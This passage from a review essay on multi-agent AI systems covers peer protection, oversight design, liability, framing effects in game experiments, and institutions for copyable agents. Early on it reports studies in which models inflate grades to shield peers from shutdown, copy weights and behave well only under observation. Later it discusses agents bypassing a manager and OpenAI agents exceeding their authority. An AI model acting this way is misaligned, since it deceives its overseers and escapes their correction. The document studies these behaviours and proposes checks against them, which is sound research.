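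The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between people and AI agents. This is good evidence against the idea that models side with AI against humans. They may have learned a general reluctance to harm colleagues, which safety training could have extended to AI colleagues.

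Song's team also lists three other possible explanations: role-playing, imitation of patterns in training text, and a real motive to preserve others. The first two are plausible because stories about loyal colleagues are common, and a model could infer that the relationship should matter from a document that gives a peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. Simple misunderstanding is less likely, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where it protected a peer in the replication, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

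More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more. The replication also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of training. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, which would have looked like a large improvement in a test that measured only that behavior. But behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and the total rate of misconduct stayed at about 15% to 18%.

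The experiments cannot show how strong the models' concern for their peers is. The models received no reward for an honest assessment, so r was 0 and even a tiny concern could have been enough to make a model protect its peer, unless it gave separate weight to following instructions. A better test would vary the reward for honesty and the penalty the peer faces. If models protected a peer from a shutdown but not from a minor correction, that would suggest that they were weighing the peer's loss. If they inflated grades equally in both cases, a habit of generous grading would be more likely.

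A company can reduce the problem without knowing its cause. The grader does not need to know that a C leads to a shutdown, and someone else can decide whether to shut an agent down. Companies already separate such duties among employees.

Protecting a peer is also different from failing to report one. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to reveal an organisation's secrets when this serves the public. This would address cases where the principal is the wrongdoer, but an agent that misread its instructions or believed a forged document could expose an innocent firm. Reporting another agent to one's own principal is much less risky, but no agent alerted a person during the attack on Hugging Face.

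### Identity, records and group tests

*Risks and Controls* groups systems by how far their agents fall under a common authority. One organisation may run all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can inspect and stop its own agents, but it needs others' cooperation to inspect theirs. It may also misjudge which situation it is in. For example, a firm that built a service for human customers loses full control of the system once a customer sends an agent.

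The Gradient Institute's interviews with companies suggest that many of these problems are still at an early stage. In mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents across departments on purpose, and their customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. The interviews covered only some firms, and agents can also interact through shared documents or code without anyone planning it.

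With identification, an overseer can tell which agent acted and for whom. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Fines and reports require both, since an overseer has to find an agent before punishing it. Neither by itself would reveal that several properly identified agents were doing something harmful together.

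Records therefore need to cover what passes between agents. *Risks and Controls* recommends recording what each agent received and what it inferred. In the travel booking, such a record would show when the booking agent assumed the departure airport. Agents should not be able to edit these records. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations using agents secure access to incident records and allow independent review. Without that access, a firm whose supplier's agent caused a loss might have only its own records of the exchange.

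The most direct remedy is to test the group as a whole. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to situations in which failure would do more harm. In the advertising example, testers could run both agents with a manager who sometimes makes mistakes and check whether the agents still wait. They would also have to try different group sizes, since Flint and colleagues found that groups of ten can settle on different conventions from groups of a thousand.

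Such tests were still rare in August 2026. Anderson found only two examples in developers' published safety reports: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capability in the report on Claude Opus 5. Developers cannot test every group of agents that their customers might assemble, so the companies that combine the agents will have to do some of the testing.

AI reviewers could help with the volume of records, but the Gradient Institute's *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026) warns that their agreement can look like reliability when they share blind spots. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. But Ross and colleagues found similar errors in models from different developers, so a better check would be to plant known faults in the records and count the ones that every reviewer misses.

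### Who is liable

Agents cannot pay damages, so people or organisations have to bear the cost of an accident. Deciding which ones should pay is difficult when nobody foresaw how the agents would interact. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents this problem as an impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that people and agents should be responsible only for outcomes they helped cause, and only to the extent that they could have foreseen them. It also requires the shares of responsibility to add up to the whole.

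Suppose an accident involves a developer, a company using the agent and a supplier, and by this standard they can bear at most 30%, 20% and 10% of the responsibility. These limits add up to 60%, so 40% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. According to the theorem, such gaps become unavoidable once the group is autonomous enough.

The law can avoid the gap by dropping the second condition. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if it could not have foreseen them. This may seem unfair to the company, but otherwise the cost falls on a victim who usually had even less control. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to watch for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

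Dividing liability can weaken that incentive. Suppose two firms' agents have a 2% chance each year of jointly causing $100,000 of damage, an expected cost of $2,000. Either firm could halve the risk by spending $800 on monitoring, which would reduce the expected cost by $1,000. If each firm pays half of any damage, it saves only $500 by monitoring, so neither monitors. This is a social dilemma over oversight. The firms could solve it with a contract that makes one of them responsible for monitoring and for all the damage, provided that firm has enough money or insurance to pay.

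### Human approval at machine speed

Requiring a person to approve every action works only when there are few actions. If 80 agents each make a request every ten minutes, they make 480 an hour. A person who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour, so keeping up would take 16 people doing nothing else. The reviewers may also need to understand how the requests fit together, and 80 agents form 3,160 pairs.

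Sending every decision to a person can undermine oversight, because overworked reviewers make more mistakes, which could also make agents less willing to wait for them. In the off-switch game, an agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5 when β is 1, but only if it is between −0.25 and 0.25 when β is 2. With β at 2, each advertising agent, with its estimate of 0.48, would bypass the manager even when the other campaign was off.

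*Risks and Controls* recommends relying more on automatic limits. A person could approve a budget and a list of permitted suppliers, and the agents could place small orders within those limits without asking. A person would still review requests for payments above the limit or for actions that cannot be undone. Data & Society adds that these reviewers need enough time, training and expertise, and the authority to intervene. Without that authority, reviewers can be blamed for decisions they had no power to refuse.

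Automatic limits can also fail when they apply only to individual agents. If each of 80 agents may spend $100 without approval, together they can spend $8,000, so the limit has to apply to their combined spending. Limits on creating new agents also have to apply to the group as a whole. *Risks and Controls* recommends that a new agent generally receive only some of the permissions of the agent that created it.

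An order to stop must reach these new agents too. If a company's agents hire others over the internet, the company has no equivalent of the contract net's termination message unless those agents' owners have agreed to obey one.

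## Does the choice of model change the predictions?

Suppose a bakery's ordering agent hires an outside agent to find flour. The bakery's owner could describe the arrangement in the ordering agent's prompt as a partnership among local businesses or as a deal in a competitive market, and the choice may change what the agents do. An analyst could also describe it either way, in a paper that neither agent will read. The analyst's description doesn't change the agents' behavior, but it affects what the analyst expects them to do and which evidence the analyst thinks is worth collecting.

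### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

Psychologists first tested the effect of such wording on people. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and, separately, Israeli trainee pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. They called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others, but kept the rules and payoffs the same. According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, the students were more than twice as likely to cooperate in the Community Game. The game's name also predicted choices far better than the players' reputations did.

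The word "community" may have made players care more about one another, but a change in what they expected of one another would be enough to produce the same result. Suppose a player feels so guilty about getting ahead that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 to them instead of 3. Defecting is then worth 1 whatever the partner does. Cooperating is worth 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 if not, so if the partner cooperates with probability b, it is worth 2b on average. The player cooperates if b is above 1/2. A name that raises b from 0.4 to 0.6 makes this player switch from defecting to cooperating without making them care any more about their partner.

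If a game's name affects players by changing what they expect of each other, it should have no effect when they have nothing to guess. *Investigating Dishonesty* describes experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other. They also found no effect when only one player had a choice to make. In the dictator game, where the other player also has no move, Dreber and colleagues found no effect of the name, but Chang and colleagues found one when they presented the game to Americans as a matter of taxes. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* notes that Liberman and colleagues' players also differed in what they expected of their partners.

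Including the word "community" in a game's name does not always increase cooperation. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) ran two studies of a game in which one member of a group contributes before the others. Contributions were lowest when they called it the Community Game and called the leader only a "first mover", mainly because those leaders gave less. In an earlier version of the work, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), controlling for players' beliefs removed the difference between the names. Beliefs may not be the whole explanation, since *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found that both beliefs and concern for others helped predict contributions.

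### Describing the situation to language models

Early language models differed in how much a game's setting affected their choices. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, placed four games in five settings, such as a diplomatic meeting and a conversation between friends, and stated the payoffs each time. One model always cooperated with a friend in all four games. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the setting and GPT-4 mainly to the game.

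Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, replaced the payoff table with stories. For each combination of topic, relationship and real or imaginary world, a language model wrote 100 stories that were supposed to have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases and with enemies in 44%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 54% and 40%. The topic made a large difference too:

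| Cooperation rate by topic | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business** | 54% | 63% | 67% |
| **Business in the United States** | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| **Social events** | 45% | 48% | 66% |
| **Sporting events** | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| **Global politics in the 21st century** | 75% | 74% | 70% |

The three models cooperated at least as much in business stories as in stories about social events, which suggests that a market setting did not make them selfish. But when the business was in the United States, all three cooperated about 24 percentage points less than in the general business stories, and Robinson and Burden could not establish why.

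One possible reason is that the stories had different payoffs. Robinson and Burden had told the story-writing model not to state them, so each story only hinted at what the characters could gain or lose. In one, the World Bank can get "a short-term reputation boost" by breaking ranks with the International Monetary Fund, but this would frustrate the Fund. The two institutions have worked together since the 1940s, so the harm from that frustration could easily outweigh the boost, and even a selfish player might cooperate. Although the models were told to ignore future consequences, the gap between allies and enemies may still reflect different stakes as well as different relationships. Reversing the order of the options also changed 15% of Llama's and Claude's decisions and 21% of GPT-4o's.

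When Pal and colleagues added "Try to get more points than the other agent" to the prompt of their repeated game, with the payoffs still visible, four of the five models defected in every situation. That instruction changes the goal, because an agent that wants the largest possible lead in effect gives its partner's payoff a weight of −1. Asking the models to keep the other agent's welfare in mind amounts to giving that payoff a positive weight, and it made them more forgiving.

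The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is a better test of the effect of wording, because the original prompt already defined an agent's reward as its total points. Given this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o still switched from conditional cooperation to almost constant defection. A selfish player has no reason to defect that often in a long game with partners who reward cooperation.

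The wording can also make payoffs harder to see. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked models to vote for A or B. Anyone who voted for A would survive, while those who voted for B would survive only if more than half chose B. One prompt stated that A was safe. The other said that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, and left models to infer that A was safe either way. With the second prompt, the share choosing B rose from 7% to 97% among Claude models, from 2% to 67% among GPT models and from 35% to 53% among Grok models, though the Grok difference could be due to chance.

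Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice. But if everyone chose A, everyone would survive, so B helps only if some others also choose B. The second prompt may have made models more cooperative or hidden the safe option from them. Each model also answered each prompt only five times.

A role can change the stakes even when the facts stay the same. In *Framing the commons*, Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026) had six agents discuss whether firms on a shared river should use and trade water freely or accept strict limits in dry seasons. The group supported free use in seven of eight discussions. Warnings about drought did not change the outcome. When the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, several agents replied that water prices would discourage overuse. They had adopted a market model without being told to.

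The agents chose strict limits only when they played landowners who cared for the land over the long term, and chose free use when they played landowners looking for quick returns. This is a plausible response to incentives, since an owner who plans to stay loses more from a dry river than one who plans to sell. Ghadjari and colleagues tried the long-term role only once, with a single family of models.

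Sometimes the names of the actions matter more than the description of the relationship. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four open models, and the larger ones cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the framing and payoffs changed. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mixture of the two. This makes it harder to interpret results from prompts like the moral version in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which keeps the payoffs of the plain version but renames defection as exploiting the other person "for personal gain". A model might avoid that option because of its name, regardless of how the prompt describes the relationship.

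There is therefore good evidence that wording affects language models, but much less that the words "community" and "market" do. The closest test, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, mixed the two vocabularies by retelling the game with "community members" who make "investments", and the retelling had little effect. A better experiment would present the same payoff table under each name, use neutral names for the actions and vary their order. It would also ask each agent how likely its partner was to cooperate, and include a version in which only one agent has a choice. If the name mattered only when both agents could choose, it would probably be changing what they expect of each other, as it seems to in people.

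### Two relationships, or four

Agents may not describe themselves accurately, so analysts need to be able to tell a community from a market by how the agents behave. In 1979, the psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished communal relationships, in which people help because somebody needs it, from exchange relationships, in which they help in return for a benefit received or expected and keep track of what each side owes. Quick repayment is polite between business partners but can seem cold between friends, because it implies that the help created a debt.

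Clark later tested this difference with pairs of people who searched a page of numbers for a joint reward. Strangers often chose a pen of a different colour from their partner's, which made each person's contribution visible, but friends did so less often. An analyst could similarly check whether AI agents keep records of favours, and whether they still do when nobody will use the records to settle a debt.

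The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed four basic models of human relationships in the early 1990s. Two of them resemble community and market, and the others are based on authority and equality. Each suggests a different way for two bakeries to divide 60 bags of flour:

| Relational model | How people divide things | Example with 60 bags |
|---|---|---|
| **Communal sharing** | By need, from a common stock | A bakery with a large wedding order takes what it needs |
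| **Authority ranking** | The higher-ranking party decides and has duties to the lower | The senior bakery chooses first and makes sure the other can open |
| **Equality matching** | In equal shares, by turns or by returning like for like | Each bakery gets 30 bags |
| **Market pricing** | By price or in proportion | The bakeries buy 35 and 25 bags at $5 each |

The additional models fit some behaviour that "community" and "market" describe badly. Tit-for-tat returns like for like, and GPT-4o's even splits in the dictator game look more like equality matching than a fixed weight on the other player's payoff. The July coordinator's assignments looked like authority ranking, although agents may have accepted them only because the plan was useful.

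A single division of the flour can still fit two models. If the bakery with the wedding order needs 35 bags and is willing to pay for them, it gets 35 under both communal sharing and market pricing. To tell the models apart, an experimenter could reduce that bakery's budget but not its need. The bakery would then get fewer bags under market pricing but still get 35 under communal sharing.

### Changes that separate the explanations

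The same problem arises with a single cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent might cooperate because it cares about its partner, because it expects something in return, or because a contract penalises defection. These reasons can combine. Suppose an agent adds 0.2 times its partner's payoff to its own, and has a 40% chance after each round of playing another against a partner that uses grim trigger. Defecting gains it 0.6 now (3 instead of 2.4) but loses it 1.2 in each later round. There are two-thirds of a later round on average, so the expected loss is 0.8, which exceeds the gain, and the agent cooperates.

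Neither reason would have been enough alone. With the same weight but no future, the agent would defect, and so would a selfish agent with a 40% chance of another round. Asking whether such an agent belongs to a community or a market has no single answer, but changing one condition at a time can show what its cooperation depends on:

| Change | If concern explains the help | If an expected return explains it | If payment or a contract explains it |
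|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner becomes a stranger** | It continues if the concern extends to strangers | It stops unless the two will meet again or others will hear about it | It continues if the same terms cover the stranger |
| **The agents will never meet again** | It continues | It stops unless others will hear about it | It continues |
| **The payment or contract ends** | It continues | It continues | It stops |
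| **An overseer asks for a report on a peer** | The agent protects the peer, especially from a heavy penalty | The agent reports unless it expects the peer to return a favour or retaliate | The agent reports if that pays more than silence |

Each change has to keep everything else the same, which is difficult in practice. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 100-round game in which some agents keep the same partner throughout and others change partners. It calls the actions "Blue" and "Yellow", which avoids one source of bias. But agents with changing partners also receive no history of any particular partner. If they cooperated less, the cause could be either the missing history or the lack of a shared future.

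The third change has given the clearest result so far. Most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated under contracts and defected without them, so exchange explains their cooperation much better than concern does. The second change has given a less conclusive result. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated even in a round they knew was the last, which is consistent with concern. But three of those four defected almost constantly when also told to maximise their own points, so any concern they had was easy to override. To rule out habit as well, an experimenter could combine the first three changes and then, as Huynh and colleagues did, remove the benefit of cooperating.

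Describing AI agents as a "community" can lead to opposite predictions about whether they will oversee one another. Members of Kornfeld and Hewitt's scientific community look for one another's errors, while members of a loyal group may hide them. "Market" is ambiguous too, because an agent that reports a peer for a reward might also keep quiet for a bribe. A definite prediction requires specifying how much an agent that witnesses misconduct cares about the peer and the victims, and what it would gain from reporting.

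Clark and Mills's distinction between communal and exchange relationships suggests that paying an agent to help could make it help less. Suppose an agent helps its partner in 80% of cases for free, and an experimenter starts paying it a little each time it helps. The payment makes helping more attractive to both a selfish agent and one with a positive concern weight. If help fell to 60%, neither selfishness nor a positive concern weight would explain the drop, but a shift from a communal to an exchange relationship might.

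### OpenAI's agents as a disaster crowd

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the two groups of OpenAI agents to people in a disaster. Simon, who spent years studying how people communicate in emergencies, proposes that an analogy with human groups is worth using if it leads to distinctions or expectations that a simpler account does not. When normal channels fail, people gather on whichever ones still work, form new groups, invent rules and make some sacrifices to help strangers. OpenAI's agents had no approved way to communicate, and they did many of the same things on the wiki and the July message board.

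Incentives alone explain much of this, because the agents shared a goal. Simon also suggests that groups of agents function well when they share a pressing task. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no such task, and one large study found that most never returned to conversations they had started. But selfish agents would also coordinate more when they had more to gain from it.

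A pressing task is not enough either. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by combining what they know. Groups of fifty or more agents never solved the hardest of these tasks.

The comparison is more useful for understanding beliefs, which simple incentive models usually take as given. Simon studied rumours on WhatsApp after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, when the military restricted official information. People were more likely to believe rumours that sounded like statements from the military spokesperson. The July agents similarly accepted one another's claims that a judge would inspect their records, although none had seen it do so. Signing messages helped them check who had made a claim but not whether it was true.

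Simon therefore raises the possibility that better authentication could help false beliefs spread. An experimenter could test this by planting the same false claim in signed and unsigned messages and counting the agents that act on it. Simon also distinguishes between whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its authority, which people often expect to go together. The July agents coordinated imperfectly, held inaccurate beliefs, and exceeded their authority.

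Simon's account gives less support to the idea that the agents formed a community with shared feelings. Human hashtags can express solidarity as well as organise information, but Simon found no evidence that the agents' conventions expressed solidarity. Even the similar labels on the two message boards had different practical uses. On the wiki, "ZZZ" protected pages from a moderator who was deleting them in alphabetical order, while "zz" on the July board moved messages to the top of a list in reverse order. This difference weakens the case that the second group inherited the label from the first.

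The agents' sacrifices for others are also hard to interpret. Disaster researchers infer altruism from what people do and how they explain it, but an agent's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour. A better test would use agents that had already passed their own tasks. People who are safe often go to a disaster to help, so if the agents behave like a disaster crowd, some should stay to help those still stuck. Agents that joined only for their own benefit would leave.

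Simon worked from published accounts, without access to the full transcripts. The two incidents both involved agents from the same developer, so they are not independent confirmations of the comparison.

### Institutions for agents that can be copied

The market model also draws on human life. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that familiar economic institutions assume that participants cannot be copied. When a baker sells a cake, the same person usually has the skill, owes the work, does it and receives the money. Software can separate these roles. An owner can copy an agent's skill without copying its debts, or start a worker that exists for only one task.

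Gurney and Morstatter built a simulation with sixteen providers that plan routes, an exact copy of each provider's planning skill, and eight customers. The customers posted 64 tasks and set aside the payment in advance, and the tasks competed for four computing slots. The simulation ran under three sets of rules, which treated the copies differently:

| | Copy as a new supplier | Copy as licensed capacity | Copy as a successor |
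|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the copied skill** | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| **Who owes the work** | The copy | A temporary worker with no account | The original and its successor together |
| **Who receives the payment** | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the work |
| **Economic participants at the end** | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary workers | 40 |

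All the tasks succeeded under each set of rules, with identical routes, task assignments and completion times. The simulation does not show which rules are more efficient or how agents would respond to them, because the rules never affected the work and nothing went wrong.

The differences would have mattered if the task had failed. Suppose whoever owes the work must also pay for mistakes. A new supplier might have earned enough to compensate the customer. A temporary worker has no account and disappears after the task, so the customer would get nothing while the original provider kept the payment. Under the third set of rules, the customer could also seek compensation from the other member of the pair.

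Gurney and Morstatter keep the focus on incentives, but argue that nobody can work them out before deciding who the players are. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two selfish copies of an agent that each keep their own points should both defect. But if one owner receives both copies' points, the total is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do. A copy that wants to maximise the owner's total should cooperate, even if it doesn't care about the other copy.

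Gurney and Morstatter accept that a wider search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that markets and contracts suit more than human limitations. An experimenter could give two copies of a model the same payoff table and tell them either that each keeps its own points or that one owner receives the total. Copies that defected in both cases would be treating each other as separate traders even when their points went to the same owner.
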